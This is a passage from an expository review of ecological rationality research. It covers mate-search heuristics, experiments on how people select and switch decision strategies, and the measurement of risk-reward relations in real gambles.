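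The 37% rule does badly on the last four aims because in 37% of searches the best candidate is among those passed over. Nobody who comes later can then reach the aspiration level, so the searcher ends up with the last person in line, who is on average mediocre. A quarter of these searches end with someone from the bottom quarter, which is 0.37 × 0.25, or about 9%, of all searches. The average value of the chosen mate is about 0.63 × 99 + 0.37 × 50, or 81. (The 72% in the table comes from the same arithmetic, not from Todd and Miller.) A searcher who passes over only nine people misses the best candidate this way 9% of the time, and the best of nine is still a fairly demanding standard.

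The advantage of short searches thus depends heavily on the assumption that people keep their standards until the last candidate and then take anyone. A searcher who gradually lowered their standards, the way Simon's house seller lowers his price as the days run out, would avoid most of the bad outcomes, and passing over the first 37% of candidates would then do much less harm. Todd and Miller expected other simple rules to beat theirs on some of these measures.

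Passing over fewer people also saves time. With 100 candidates, the searcher sees 74 people on average before choosing under the 37% rule, and about 34 when passing over 10%. When Todd and Miller raised the number of candidates to 1,000, the best share to pass over fell to between 1% and 3% for every aim except finding the single best. That is 10 to 30 people, hardly more than with 100 candidates. They concluded that a searcher need not know how many candidates there will be and can "Try a Dozen". With 1,000 candidates, a searcher who does this sees about 65 people on average, compared with about 740 under the 37% rule.

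Sampling 12 candidates before choosing works well when there are between about 100 and several thousand. With 20 candidates, the best one would be among the first dozen 60% of the time, and Kepler, who had 11, would have run out before he could choose. Todd and Miller used their result to answer the economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger, who argued in 1996 that people search too little before they marry and cited divorce and unhappy marriages as evidence. The simulation shows that a short search can be enough. It doesn't show whether real searches are long enough, because the simulated searchers don't have to find out what a candidate is like.

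### When the candidates also choose

In a second simulation, Todd and Miller gave 100 men and 100 women distinct values between 0 and 100. Everyone could see the value of the people they met, but did not necessarily know their own. After a period of "adolescence", in which people met the other sex but could not yet pair up, the program repeatedly introduced men and women at random. A couple formed only if both made an offer.

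When all 200 people used Try a Dozen, only about eight couples formed, because the rule gives everybody standards that only the most desirable people can meet. Someone with a value of 60 is acceptable only to a person whose first 12 encounters were all below 60, and the chance of that is 0.6¹², or 0.2%. For someone with a value of 90, the chance is 28%.

If people passed over just one person, about half of them found a partner, but the partners differed by nearly 25 points on average. Such couples are unlikely to last. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that men and women can always be paired so that no man and woman would both prefer each other to their partners. Everyone in Todd and Miller's population agrees about who is desirable, so the only such arrangement pairs the best with the best, the second best with the second best, and so on. Couples who typically differ by 25 points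 are far from this arrangement.

Todd and Miller then tried rules based on a person's own value.

| Rule for making an offer | Couples out of 100 | Who finds a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Accept anyone above your own value minus five | most | People of all values, well matched |
| Raise your standard after every offer, lower it after every refusal | about 40 | Mostly the lower half |
| The same, but count only offers from people above your self-image and refusals from people below it | about 40 | Mostly the upper half, about 10 points apart |
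| As in the row above, but move your self-image halfway to the other person's value | about 50 | Closer to an even mix the longer people learn, and better matched |

The rule in the first row works best, but people can't directly know their own value, which depends on who else is around and changes with age. The remaining rules let them learn it. The simplest of these fails because people in the upper half get many offers, from anybody, and come to rate themselves too highly to accept most partners. Counting only surprising offers and refusals removes this error, and the halfway step lets people learn more from bigger surprises. For someone with a self-image of 50, an offer from a 100 raises it to 75, an offer from a 60 raises it only to 55, and a refusal from a 30 lowers it to 40. Most of the benefit comes within about 20 encounters.

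Try a Dozen therefore fits an environment of passive options, such as televisions, and fails when the options are also searching by the same rule. Other searchers are part of the environment, so how well a rule fits depends on the rules everyone else uses. Todd and Miller gave the whole population one rule at a time, which let them compare populations but not test whether one person would gain by using a different rule. They proposed to settle that with simulations in which rules compete over generations. They also acknowledged that real people disagree about who is attractive and that new people keep entering the search.

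Todd, in *Coevolved Cognitive Mechanisms in Mate Search* (2007), compares someone looking for a mate with a driver who wants to park near a cinema. The free spaces depend on where earlier drivers parked, and each driver who parks changes the problem for the next. Allen, Todd and Weinberg (2012), in *Reasoning and Rationality*, generalise this, arguing that minds adapt to their environments and also reshape them through their decisions.

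### Marriage ages and speed dates

In 2005 Todd, the demographer Francesco Billari and Jorge Simão compared rules of this kind with records of when people marry. In many countries the rate of first marriage rises quickly with age and then declines slowly. Simulated people who adjusted their aspiration levels as they met possible partners produced a similar curve, but only if they differed substantially from one another. This is modest support for the rules, because a curve of that shape could also arise in other ways, for example if the pressure to marry grew as more of one's friends married.

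Speed dating, in which people talk to a series of strangers for a few minutes each and say whom they would like to meet again, lets researchers observe individual choices. Todd and three colleagues studied 46 adults at such an event. Beforehand, the participants said that they wanted partners like themselves, but this did not predict their choices. The men chose by looks. The women were much choosier, and those who thought themselves more attractive chose men who were more desirable overall. *Choosing a mate* (2007), a news report on the study, describes the women as using their looks to obtain security and commitment, though a few minutes' conversation can hardly establish either.

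The women's choices resemble the rule of setting one's standard by one's own value, but the men's do not, whereas both sexes used the same rule in Todd and Miller's model. The event also tested only part of the theory, because participants can say yes to several people and so never have to decide when to stop searching. Other researchers modelled choices at speed-dating events of different sizes and found that people with many options paid more attention to things they could see at once, such as height and weight, and less to education and occupation. This suggests that people simplify as the amount of information grows, though it doesn't show that they choose better as a result.

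### The parts of a rule

Todd and Gigerenzer's group builds its heuristics from rules for searching, for stopping the search, and for deciding.

| Heuristic | Search | Stop | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Look up cues, the most valid first | At the first cue that separates the options | Choose the option it favours |
| Minimalist | Look up cues in random order | At the first cue that separates the options | Choose the option it favours |
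| Tallying | Look up cues in any order | When no cues remain | Choose the option with more favourable cues |
| Try a Dozen | Meet candidates as they come | At the first who beats the best of the first 12 | Choose that candidate |

The parts are interchangeable. Take-the-best and the Minimalist differ only in how they order the search. A new rule might combine the search order of take-the-best with counting, and stop when one city is two cues ahead. Someone using it to compare Hamburg and Cologne would count one cue for Hamburg, a state capital, and then one for Cologne, which has a one-letter licence plate. No later cue separates the two, so the person would have to guess. Parts can also be reused for other subjects, since people looking for jobs or flats face a sequence of options much as people looking for a mate do.

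With enough parts, a researcher can assemble far more rules than anyone could test. In 2016 Todd and Brighton described two ways of narrowing them down. The upward route starts with the goals an organism has in its environment, such as finding food or a mate, and the abilities it has gained through evolution and learning, such as recognising names or imitating others. Researchers combine these abilities into rules, use simulation and mathematics to find the environments where each rule succeeds, and then test whether people use it there. The recognition heuristic, for example, starts from the ability to recognise a name.

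The downward route starts from the statistical problem of predicting new cases from a few old ones when nobody can calculate the best answer. Researchers take an established method and leave information out, which adds some bias but reduces variance. Dropping the weights and the overlap between cues from multiple regression gives tallying. Dropping the overlap and every cue after the first that separates the options gives take-the-best, and also dropping the order of the cues gives the Minimalist. One principle thus accounts for all three rules, but researchers already knew them, so they do not show that the downward route can discover new ones.

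The mate-search study used both approaches. Todd and Miller obtained Try a Dozen by simplifying the known solution to the dowry problem, first shortening the sample and then dropping the need to know how many candidates there are. For mutual search they had no such solution to simplify, so they asked what information a searcher would have and built their rules from offers and refusals.

### Behaviour as a function of toolbox and environment

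In 1936 Kurt Lewin summed up his psychology in the formula B = f(P, E): behaviour depends on the person and the environment. Todd and Gigerenzer replace the person with the set of heuristics that he or she can draw on:

Behavior = f(adaptive toolbox, environment).

They then split the function into s, which selects a tool from the toolbox in a given environment, and g, which turns that tool and environment into behaviour. The formula is nearly empty until someone specifies s and g, which they try to do with three examples. In one, a patient trusts the doctor, and the environment consists of lawsuits, fees and the doctor's grasp of statistics.

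The second example concerns how parents divide their time. Among 1,296 families in Syracuse, New York, children with one sibling got equal amounts of care up to the age of 18. In larger families the middle children got less than the oldest and youngest, and the gap was wider when the births were further apart. Todd and Gigerenzer explain the whole pattern by a rule that many parents report, which is to divide time equally among their children. Suppose parents have a fixed amount of time each year and three children born three years apart. Measured in years of the parents' full attention, the oldest gets 3 from three years alone, 1.5 from three years shared with one sibling, and 4 from 12 years shared with two, a total of 8.5. The youngest also gets 8.5, because he or she has three years alone at the end. The middle child is never alone and gets 7. The difference is always half the interval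 between births, and there is no difference with two children.

This is the most convincing of the three examples because one can calculate the result from the rule and the spacing. It also shows that unequal results need not come from unequal affection. However, it explains what parents do without showing that the rule serves them well. Parents who want their children to get equal shares by the age of 18 would have to treat them unequally before then.

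The third example is a study of burglary by Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami. They showed 40 pairs of houses, described by eight cues, to 40 burglars in a British prison, 40 police officers and 40 graduate students, and asked which house in each pair was more likely to be burgled. Take-the-best described the choices of 34 burglars and 31 officers, but only one student, better than a weighted sum of the cues did. The burglars ranked the presence of an alarm first, while the officers ranked access through doors and windows first, so two groups can disagree even when they use the same kind of rule. The burglars had committed 57 burglaries on average, so the study suggests how experts choose. It doesn't show that their way of choosing fits the environment, because it had no record of which houses burglars would actually have entered.

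In all three examples, Todd and Gigerenzer already know or infer which rule people use. They grant that the function s, which would predict the rule, is still largely unknown. *Embodied bounded rationality* (Gallagher, Viale and Gallese, 2023) summarises a biological basis for s that Samuel Nordli and Todd have proposed. A circuit that links the cortex with two deeper parts of the brain, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, controls movement in all vertebrates and has hardly changed during evolution. It also helps animals form habits and learn by trial and error. Nordli and Todd suggest that in humans the same circuit came to regulate thinking as well, so that people select a heuristic much as a fish selects a movement. They apply this idea to recognition-based rules and to *elimination by aspects*, in which a person considers desired features one at a time and discards the options that lack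 each one. If they are right, the toolbox does not need a separate mechanism for each tool. However, their proposal does not by itself predict which heuristics people will learn, because the circuit can learn many habits.

### David Over's objections

David Over, who studies reasoning, reviewed the group's 1999 book in 2000, and Todd, Fiddick and Krauss replied in the same journal with *Ecological rationality and its contents* (2000). Over thought that a theory with a different heuristic for each environment implied a mind made of a great many specialised modules. Todd's group answered that one simple rule can serve many subjects if it receives different information, and that simplicity should keep the number of rules small. The equal split supports this, since both parents and investors use it. But they did not say how many rules there are, so the worry that the toolbox needs too many remains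 open.

Over also doubted that evolution could have prepared anyone to compare German cities. Todd and colleagues agreed that the ancestral world had no German cities, but claimed that cues of very unequal value were common there and that a rule suited to such cues also works on cities. Their distinction between the structure of a problem and its subject matter is sound, but they offered no measurements of ancestral environments to support the claim about cues.

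They rejected two further inferences they found in his review. The first was that heuristics that rely on the environment should always give correct answers. They replied that all methods make errors in an uncertain world, and that one has to ask whether simple rules make more errors than complicated ones. The second was that a complex environment requires a complex mind. They argued that evolution often reuses a simple mechanism for a harder problem if it still works reasonably well.

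Over's best objection is that people need ideas about causes as well as observed frequencies. If a coin lands heads in four of five spins, we do not conclude that the probability of heads is 80%, because we see that the coin is symmetrical and know how spinning works. Todd and colleagues conceded the example, but pointed out that frequencies carry information about sample size, so 400 heads in 500 spins would justify that conclusion even though four in five do not. A fair coin gives at least four heads in five spins about 19% of the time, so the small sample is a reason for caution, but it does not explain why we expect about half heads. We expect that because of what we know about the coin, and no heuristic in the book supplies that knowledge.

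Todd and Brighton later raised a version of the modularity objection themselves. They warned that without a well-developed theory of which structures suit which rules, the study of ecological rationality could turn into a collection of unconnected matches between minds and environments. Critics had accused the heuristics-and-biases programme of stamp collecting, and Wikipedia's list of biases had passed 150. Todd and Brighton thought their own programme still lacked a vocabulary for environments, an account of how people select a rule, and an explanation of why people in the same situation use different ones. The mate-search study partly meets their standard. Try a Dozen requires at least a hundred or so candidates who cannot refuse, and anyone can check whether a search for a flat or a used car meets these conditions. Todd and Miller tested the rules that learn from offers and refusals in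 only one simulated population, so they could not say in which others those rules would work.

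## Whether people switch rules when the environment changes

Todd and Gigerenzer could not explain how people choose a rule from the toolbox. Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn which rule to use from payoffs, much as animals learn which lever to press. In the first of their four experiments, which Lieder and Griffiths describe in *When to use which heuristic*, people acted as lenders and decided 168 times which of two companies was more creditworthy. They saw each company's yes-or-no ratings on a few criteria and the validity of each criterion, and they learned after every choice whether it had been right. Take-the-best gave the best results for one group, whose environment was noncompensatory, while weighted addition gave the best results for the other group.

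The two rules often favour the same company, so Rieskamp and Otto looked only at the pairs on which the rules disagree. Over seven blocks of 24 choices, the group in the noncompensatory environment agreed with take-the-best more and more often, while the other group moved towards weighted addition. In all four experiments, the rule that did best in the environment also best predicted people's choices after enough practice.

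### How payoffs could select a rule

Rieskamp and Otto's model, called strategy selection learning, gives each rule an *expectancy*, a running total of what the rule has earned. With two rules, the probability of using take-the-best on the next choice is

p = q(take-the-best) / [q(take-the-best) + q(weighted addition)],

where q is the expectancy. After each choice, the payoff goes to the rule that the person used. People start with some expectancy for each rule from earlier experience. A larger starting stock means slower learning, because each new payoff is then a smaller share of the total. The model also lets people make slips when they apply a rule.

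Suppose a correct answer earns 7 pence, and a person starts with a stock of 18 times that, or 126 pence, of which 41% belongs to take-the-best. The expectancies are then 52 for take-the-best and 74 for the other rule. If the person uses take-the-best successfully 20 times, its expectancy rises to 192 and the probability of using it again rises from 41% to 72%.

Rieskamp and Otto compared their model with three extensions of it and with a model in which people judge each new case by its similarity to remembered ones. Their model predicted the choices most accurately. But nobody can directly observe which rule a person uses. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, acknowledges that "selecting a strategy" is only an interpretation of the fact that the strategy predicts what a person does, and that a model without strategies might predict this better.

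### People who buy too much information

In Rieskamp and Otto's first experiment the ratings were free, so looking at all of them took only a little extra time. In 2003, Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks charged for information. Their 24 participants predicted 180 times which of two shares would do better, earning 7 pence for each correct answer. For each prediction they could buy up to six cues, with validities between 0.65 and 0.90, at a penny each. Guessing without buying any cues earned 3.5 pence on average, and buying all six left a profit of at most a penny. If the best cue separated the two shares, someone who bought only that cue could expect 0.9 × 7 − 1 = 5.3 pence.

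Even so, only a third of the participants always stopped at the first cue that separated the shares, as take-the-best requires. The others stopped there 70% of the time and otherwise went on buying cues. Newell and his colleagues classified 11 people as users of take-the-best and nine as users of a rule that weighs several cues, and the remaining four seemed to choose more or less at random. In a second experiment, 38% of participants kept paying for a useless cue.

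These classifications describe only the last 60 choices. When Rieskamp fitted the learning model to all 180, he estimated that 14 of the 24 initially preferred weighted addition, although the prices made it a very poor rule from the first choice. This counts against Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell's 1978 theory that people pick a rule by weighing its likely accuracy against its costs. Anyone who did that would have started with a frugal rule. The theory also has a logical problem, because weighing accuracy against costs requires a rule too, and the person would have to choose that one as well.

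The order in which people look up cues does not quite match take-the-best either. In 2004 Newell, Shanks and two colleagues let people buy cues in any order. With practice, participants turned first to cues with high *success*, the share of answers a person gets right by using only that cue and guessing when it does not separate the options. Among the German cities, the soccer cue has higher success (0.61) than the capital cue (0.51), although take-the-best looks up the capital first. Searching by success makes sense when each cue costs money.

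### Prices, payoffs and intelligence

The psychologist Arndt Bröder ran a long series of similar stock-market games. In 2000 he found that about 65% of people chose in line with take-the-best when information was expensive, a much higher share than in other studies. High prices may simply have put people off buying, whether or not the information was worth the money, so this does not prove that they had adapted. Participants also had to buy the cues in order of validity, which pushed them towards take-the-best.

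In later experiments, Bröder kept the price of cues constant and varied whether additional cues improved accuracy enough to pay for themselves. Across 11 conditions, the share of people whose choices fitted take-the-best rose with how much it earned relative to weighted addition, with a correlation of 0.83. This is the best evidence that people fit their rule to the environment and do not merely save money. But a sizeable minority in every condition used the wrong rule.

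Bröder looked for traits that distinguish the two kinds of people and found no link with any of 15 plausible personality measures. In environments where take-the-best earned more, its users did score slightly higher on intelligence tests, the opposite of what we would expect if simple rules were for people who cannot manage complicated ones. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer then had half of their participants listen for the digit nine in a stream of numbers while they chose. Take-the-best had a small advantage in this game, and 60% of the undistracted participants used it, but only 26% of the distracted ones did, while the rest of the distracted group went on combining cues.

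So adding up a few cues on a screen seems to be easy. Noticing which rule works best is harder, and both intelligence and undivided attention help with that. Bröder's games had at most three options and a handful of cues, so adding may be harder with more. The pattern does change when people must rely on memory. In another study, participants learned details about the suspects in an invented crime and later judged from memory which suspect was more likely to be guilty. Here distraction made take-the-best more common. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had intended the rule for this situation from the start, because recalling each further cue takes effort. Decision times support their view, since people classified as users of take-the-best took longer the more cues they had to recall before one separated the options.

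### What happens after a change

In a 2006 experiment by Bröder and Schiffer, participants chose among three companies' shares 160 times. Each piece of information they bought reduced their gain by 4%, so buying all 12 reduced it by 48%. After 80 choices, half of the participants moved without interruption to an environment that favoured the other rule, and half of those who moved got a hint that something had changed. Rieskamp later classified every participant as a user of either take-the-best or weighted addition.

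| Rule that the environment favours | Used it in the first 80 choices | Used it in the next 80, same environment | Used it in the next 80, having come from the other environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 79% | 77% | 65% |
| Weighted addition | 58% | 70% | 27% |

People who came from the other environment did worse in both rows than people with no experience. The difference was largest for those who had learned to rely on one cue and then needed several. Only 27% of them used weighted addition, compared with 58% of people who started in that environment.

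Bröder and Schiffer attributed this to routine. They proposed that when a task is new, people think about how to decide, then settle on a rule and stop checking whether it still works well. Decision times fit this account, since they fell during the first 20 or so choices and did not rise again after the change, even among participants who got the hint.

Rieskamp thinks that learning from payoffs is enough to explain the results. Suppose that take-the-best has built up an expectancy of 69 and weighted addition one of 19, that each success adds 1, and that after the change only weighted addition succeeds. The person will at first use weighted addition in only 19 of 88 choices, or 22%, and so will seldom discover that it is now better. By the formula for p, the two rules become equally likely after about 140 choices. Rieskamp also shows that people changed rules over time rather than settling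 on one at the start. In the environment that favoured weighted addition, take-the-best predicted more of the early choices, but weighted addition gradually came to predict more.

However, Rieskamp's model adapts more slowly than people do. With the values he estimated from the participants, weighted addition would have become the more likely rule only about 100 choices after the experiment ended. The model is slow because each rule's expectancy is a running total in which old payoffs never lose weight. Ido Erev and Greg Barron's rival model replaces the total with an average in which recent payoffs count more. If each new payoff gets a weight of 0.1, seven failures in a row cut a rule's expectancy by about half, however long it had succeeded before. Rieskamp also considers adding some forgetting to his model.

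### Switching from one problem to the next

People can also switch rules without being told whether they were right, which no model based only on payoffs explains. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson had people choose among gambles, sometimes within 15 seconds and sometimes without a time limit, with the types of problem in random order. Participants concentrated on the most probable outcome when they were under time pressure, and also when one outcome was much more probable than the others. Anja Dieckmann and Rieskamp found in 2007 that simple rules predicted choices better when the cues overlapped more, even among people who had received no feedback.

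Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people learn to predict how well each rule will do on a problem from the problem's features, such as how far the best cue stands out. People then use the rule with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for the time it takes. This model explains Rieskamp and Otto's first experiment about as well as the payoff model does. The two models differ when take-the-best is right on half of the problems in an environment and weighted addition is right on the other half. Someone who learns only which rule is better on average will then be right half the time.

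Lieder and Griffiths put 120 people in such an environment. Each participant made 30 loan decisions, and the two rules disagreed on every one. Participants picked the better company 64.6% of the time, clearly above chance, but they did not improve over the 30 choices. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that people might have used a single rule that works on both kinds of problem.

Lieder and Griffiths's *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* also tested whether people start thinking harder when it becomes worthwhile. The 144 participants included in the analysis played games of chance in a virtual casino, choosing among five gambles in each game. For the first five minutes, some games had high stakes, and thinking about the low-stakes games was a waste of time. Then games that could only lose replaced the high-stakes games, leaving the low-stakes games as the only way to win points.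 From the first block after this change to the last, the number of payoffs and probabilities that people looked at in a low-stakes game rose from 5.0 to 6.4, and the share of these games that they thought about at all rose from 49% to 59%. No version of the payoff model reproduced the whole pattern of results. The changes are small, though, and people still gave no thought to about four in ten of these games after more than five minutes of practice.

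### One rule with an adjustable threshold

Michael Lee and Tarrant Cummins suggested in 2004 that people who seem to switch between rules may be using one rule throughout and changing how much evidence they want before they decide. Newell called this an adjustable spanner, as opposed to a box of tools. The person looks up cues in order of validity and keeps a running balance of the evidence. A cue with validity v contributes

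ln[v / (1 − v)],

which is the logarithm of its odds. The search ends when one option's lead reaches a threshold, or when the cues run out, in which case the person picks whichever option is ahead.

Suppose a cue with a validity of 0.9 favours company A and two cues with validities of 0.8 favour company B. The first cue has a weight of 2.2 and the other two have weights of 1.4 each. With a threshold of 2, the person stops after the first cue and picks A, as take-the-best does. With a threshold of 3, the person also checks the other two cues. The second cue reduces A's lead to 0.8 and the third puts B ahead by 0.6, so the person picks B, as weighted addition does. Participants in Rieskamp and Otto's experiments could therefore have learned by gradually lowering or raising their thresholds.

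A rule that adds log odds offers another explanation of Lieder and Griffiths's mixed environment. In the example, B is the more probable answer if the cues are independent, and take-the-best wrongly chooses A. Lowering the validities of B's two cues to 0.75 and 0.7 makes A the better choice, because their log odds sum to 1.9, against 2.2 for A. Weighted addition then wrongly chooses B, because 0.75 + 0.7 is more than 0.9. A person who adds log odds chooses correctly in both cases without switching rules.

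It is hard to tell the two accounts apart from choices alone, because a researcher can describe any switch from one rule to another as a change of threshold. Data on search are more useful, because someone who uses take-the-best stops at the first cue that separates the options, however weak, whereas someone with a threshold stops after a strong cue and continues after a weak one. Take-the-best doesn't easily explain Newell's participants who stopped at the first such cue only 70% of the time. A threshold would explain their behaviour if most of the other 30% of their searches began with weak cues. Newell, Lee and a colleague reported in 2007 that a model covering both take-the-best and weighing all the evidence described people's judgements better than either rule did, even after a penalty for its greater flexibility.

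### Whether a toolbox can be wrong

If a participant's choices fit neither take-the-best nor weighted addition, a researcher can always propose another rule. Andreas Glöckner and two colleagues complained that the toolbox sets no limit on new strategies. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this strategy sprawl. In the extreme case, the toolbox has one rule for each person and situation, so it can describe any choice after the fact but can't predict one.

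Bröder and Schiffer compared take-the-best with several rules that combine cues, and found no sign that people who moved into the noncompensatory environment switched to take-the-best. Rieskamp analyzed the same participants' choices but included only one rule that combines cues, and he counted 65% of those people as using take-the-best. The conclusion therefore depended on how many rules the researchers considered.

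Scheibehenne and colleagues propose penalizing each model for its flexibility. They calculate how probable the observed choices are under a model, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. The ratio of these averages for two models is the *Bayes factor*. Suppose that a person makes ten choices for which take-the-best and weighted addition lead to different choices. One model has only take-the-best, with a 10% chance of error on each choice. The other is a toolbox with both rules, in which the person picks take-the-best with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

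If all ten choices agree with take-the-best, their probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, under the one-rule model. Under the toolbox model it is 0.036 on average, because that model spreads its predictions over many mixtures of rules that did not occur. The Bayes factor is about 10 in favour of the single rule. If only six of the ten agree, the Bayes factor is about 10 in favour of the toolbox, because the one-rule model has to treat the other four choices as errors. The comparison therefore favours adding a second tool only if people use it. Scheibehenne and colleagues apply the method to decisions, children's reasoning, the learning of functions and the sorting of objects into categories.

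This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can refute a toolbox, but researchers must say in advance how plausible each mixture of rules is, and the result can depend on what they say. It also answers a narrower question than the one Todd and Gigerenzer asked. The mixture in the example is a number estimated from the choices, and we can't tell from it when a person will use which rule. Predicting that also requires a theory of selection, such as Rieskamp and Otto's.

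### Whether anyone could assemble the toolbox

Maria Otworowska and her colleagues raised a different objection in 2018. Gigerenzer and Todd had criticised classical theories of rationality for assuming a mind with superhuman powers of calculation. Otworowska's group argued that Gigerenzer and Todd's theory faces the same problem, because evolution or learning has to fit the toolbox to the environment. With 20 candidate rules there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible toolboxes, and with 40 there are about a trillion. The group proved that fitting the toolbox is *intractable*, which means that, on standard assumptions, no procedure can solve every case in a realistic amount of time. This does not follow from the number of toolboxes alone, since some problems with many possibilities are easy to solve. Patricia Rich and colleagues later argued that the difficulty remains even if the toolbox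 has to meet only a minimal standard of success.

The proofs concern what a procedure can guarantee in every possible environment. Evolution and learning guarantee nothing, but they may do well enough in the environments people have actually lived in. That is a fair reply, though anyone who makes it can no longer claim that minds must be well adapted and has to show it case by case. Rieskamp and Otto's model avoids the difficulty only because the researchers chose the two rules in its toolbox, so it just has to keep a total for each.

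Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler reply to a related worry, that a person with many tools would take a long time to choose among them. In their theory of *cognitive niches*, the situation and the person's memory usually leave only a few usable rules. Someone who has heard of Heidelberg but not of Herne can go by recognition but can't use take-the-best, because they know no facts about Herne. Someone who has heard of both cities can't go by recognition, but can use take-the-best if they remember something about each. Marewski's thesis, *Ecologically rational strategy selection*, presents selection as the joint result of memory, the environment and the available strategies.

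If memory limits which rules people can apply, choosing a rule is much easier when they rely on memory. The greater use of take-the-best in the invented crime study fits this theory. The theory helps much less in the other experiments, where a screen shows every rating of both companies or lets people buy the ratings. Memory then doesn't rule out any of the rules, and a person can apply take-the-best, tallying and weighted addition equally well. The theory also doesn't explain how any of the rules got into the toolbox.

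### Automated searches for a better theory

Jagadish and colleagues use a system of language models that proposes theories and tests them on volunteers. They started one search with take-the-best and weighted addition. In ten online experiments, 250 people chose between products that experts had rated yes or no, and two theories remained at the end. One is the single rule that raises each validity to a power, so that it behaves like tallying, weighted addition or take-the-best depending on the person's exponent. The other is a toolbox, in which people pick at random between take-the-best and a flexible form of weighted addition.

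The single rule did much better than the toolbox. Its predictions of how many people would choose each product were typically off by 10 percentage points, and the toolbox's by 22. These figures are the square roots of the published mean squared errors. On an older experiment that the system had not used, the single rule was off by 19 points, weighted addition by 23, and take-the-best and tallying by 28 each. Two earlier searches, one of them guided by people, had arrived at a similar rule, and some of the same researchers took part in them. But the toolbox in this contest was weak, because it chose among its rules at random, regardless of the environment.

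A second search used ratings on a numerical scale, and the winning theory was a form of weighted addition with diminishing returns, in which a step from 0 to 1 counts for more than a step from 4 to 5. Jagadish and colleagues then tested preregistered predictions from this theory on new participants. People's choices matched its predictions about 63% of the time on questions where it disagreed with take-the-best, about 63% where it disagreed with weighted addition, and about 68% where it disagreed with tallying. When two products had equal advantages, one low on the scale and the other high, 58% preferred the product whose advantage was low on the scale. A third prediction, that the same difference matters less when all the ratings are higher, received weak support, with 77% choosing the expected product at low ratings and 75% at high ones.

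Take-the-best and tallying were unlikely to do well on this task, because both ignore the size of the differences between ratings. Participants saw all the ratings at once, so they had no reason to save effort. They never learned whether they had chosen well, so they could not find out which rule worked. The results describe how people choose under these conditions, but they do not show whether people adapt.

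Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, repeated the search without human participants. They simulated the answers with Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, then checked the resulting theories against the ten human experiments that had numerical ratings.

| Theory | Typical error in the predicted share of choices |
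|---|---|
| Tallying | 40 points |
| Take-the-best | 33 points |
| Best theory found on simulated people | 14 points |
| Weighted addition with diminishing returns, found on these same human data | 13 points |

The best theory from the simulations starts like take-the-best, with a search through the cues in order of validity. Whether the search stops at a cue depends partly on how much that cue separates the two products relative to the other cues. If the search doesn't stop at any cue, the choice depends on a weighted sum of all of them. This is close to Lee and Cummins's idea of a single process that sometimes stops early and sometimes uses all the cues.

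## Measuring the environments people live in

Researchers chose the validities and prices in the experiments on switching rules, so the results can't show how often people meet such environments in ordinary life. The programme describes its heuristics precisely, but Todd and Brighton complained that it lacked a vocabulary for describing environments. Hertwig and colleagues call for theories of how environments get their properties. They also ask how people learn these properties without feedback, and whether simple rules still succeed against competitors. Their main example is the relation between risk and reward.

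### Large payoffs are unlikely

In *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Pleskac and Hertwig (2014) looked at six kinds of real gambles for which they could find both payoffs and probabilities.

| Gamble | Payoff | Probability | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette, 155 possible bets | Winnings per dollar | Chance of winning | Within 0.5 points of a fair bet on average |
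| British horse races, 34,443 bets | Winnings per pound | Chance that the horse wins | Within 4 points of a fair bet |
| Life insurance at an American university | Payout per dollar of premium | Chance of dying | Within 1.7 points of a fair bet |
| Bull semen for dairy cows, 136 bulls | Expected profit from the bull's daughters | Conception rate | Correlation of −0.39 |
| Psychology journals, 285 titles | Impact factor, a measure of how often others cite the journal | Share of submissions accepted | Correlation of −0.26 |
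| Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects | Amount the proposer keeps | Chance that the other player accepts | Acceptance falls as the amount rises |

A fair bet is one on which the player breaks even in the long run. If l is the price of playing, g the net gain from winning and p the chance of winning, a fair bet requires p·g = (1 − p)·l, and therefore

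p = l / (l + g).

The sum l + g is the prize. Someone who pays €5 for a ticket with a prize of €200 can guess that the chance of winning is about 2.5%. In American roulette, a winning dollar on a single number returns $36, so the formula gives 1/36, or 2.8%. The true chance is 1/38, or 2.6%, and the casino profits from the difference. Pleskac and Hertwig call this way of guessing an unknown probability the *risk–reward heuristic*. It is an example of Brunswik's vicarious functioning, because the payoff is used in place of the missing probability.

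Competition explains much of the relation. Casinos must pay enough to keep their customers but not so much that they lose money. The relation among the bulls comes from selection. Breeding companies have no reason to sell semen from a bull that is poor on both counts, so the bulls that remain are good on at least one. Among all 1,905 Holstein bulls from which the companies choose, the correlation is only −0.13. The relation in the ultimatum game has a different cause. Many people would rather get nothing than accept an insulting share, so greedy proposals are risky.

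The six gambles are not a random sample of the risks people take. Pleskac and Hertwig say they chose to begin with lotteries partly for convenience, and in the first three cases a seller sets the price with the probability in mind. The relation between payoff and probability is much weaker elsewhere. Journals' impact factors and acceptance rates have a correlation of −0.26, so impact factor accounts for about 7% of the variation in acceptance rates, and an author could infer little from it. With losses, the relation can disappear. Smallpox, for example, was both common and severe, killing at least a fifth of the people it infected.

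The measurements show how unusual laboratory gambles are. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, payoffs of around 3,000 Israeli pounds, a typical family's monthly income, came with probabilities from 0.2% to 90%. None of the real gambles combined payoffs and probabilities so freely. Brunswik had made the same complaint about factorial designs. Pleskac and Hertwig leave open whether people would still violate the axioms of expected utility theory with more representative gambles.

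### Guessing the odds from the prize

To test whether people use the relation, Pleskac and Hertwig let 138 students pay $2 to draw one of 100 numbered marbles. Each student knew the prize ($2.50, $4, $10 or $20) and first had to guess how many marbles would win. The guesses fell as the prize rose, which counts against the idea that people think an outcome is more likely when they want it more.

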